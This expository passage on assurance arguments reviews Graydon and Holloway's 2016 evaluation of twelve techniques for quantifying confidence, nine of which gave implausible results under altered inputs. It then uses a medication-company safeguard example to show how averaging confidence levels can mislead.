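The evidence for methods that calculate a numerical confidence in a whole case is weaker still. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used related theories that represent belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. The proposers had tested only two empirically. Most of the others came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, which can't show that the technique will be reliable for other cases.

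Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example to make sure they understood the technique. They then altered the inputs or the argument, keeping the original rules and weights where they could, and looked for an implausible result. They found one for 9 of the 12 techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 could give implausible results, which slightly overstates the finding. The other three aren't proven reliable, and for two of them Graydon and Holloway had no reproduced example to alter.

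Averaging confidence levels can give a misleading result. Suppose the medication company is 99% confident in its test record, 70% confident that the prompts resemble real questions, and 0% confident that every app has the safeguard. The average is about 56%, which suggests moderate confidence that the safeguard protects all users, even though the company already knows it doesn't.
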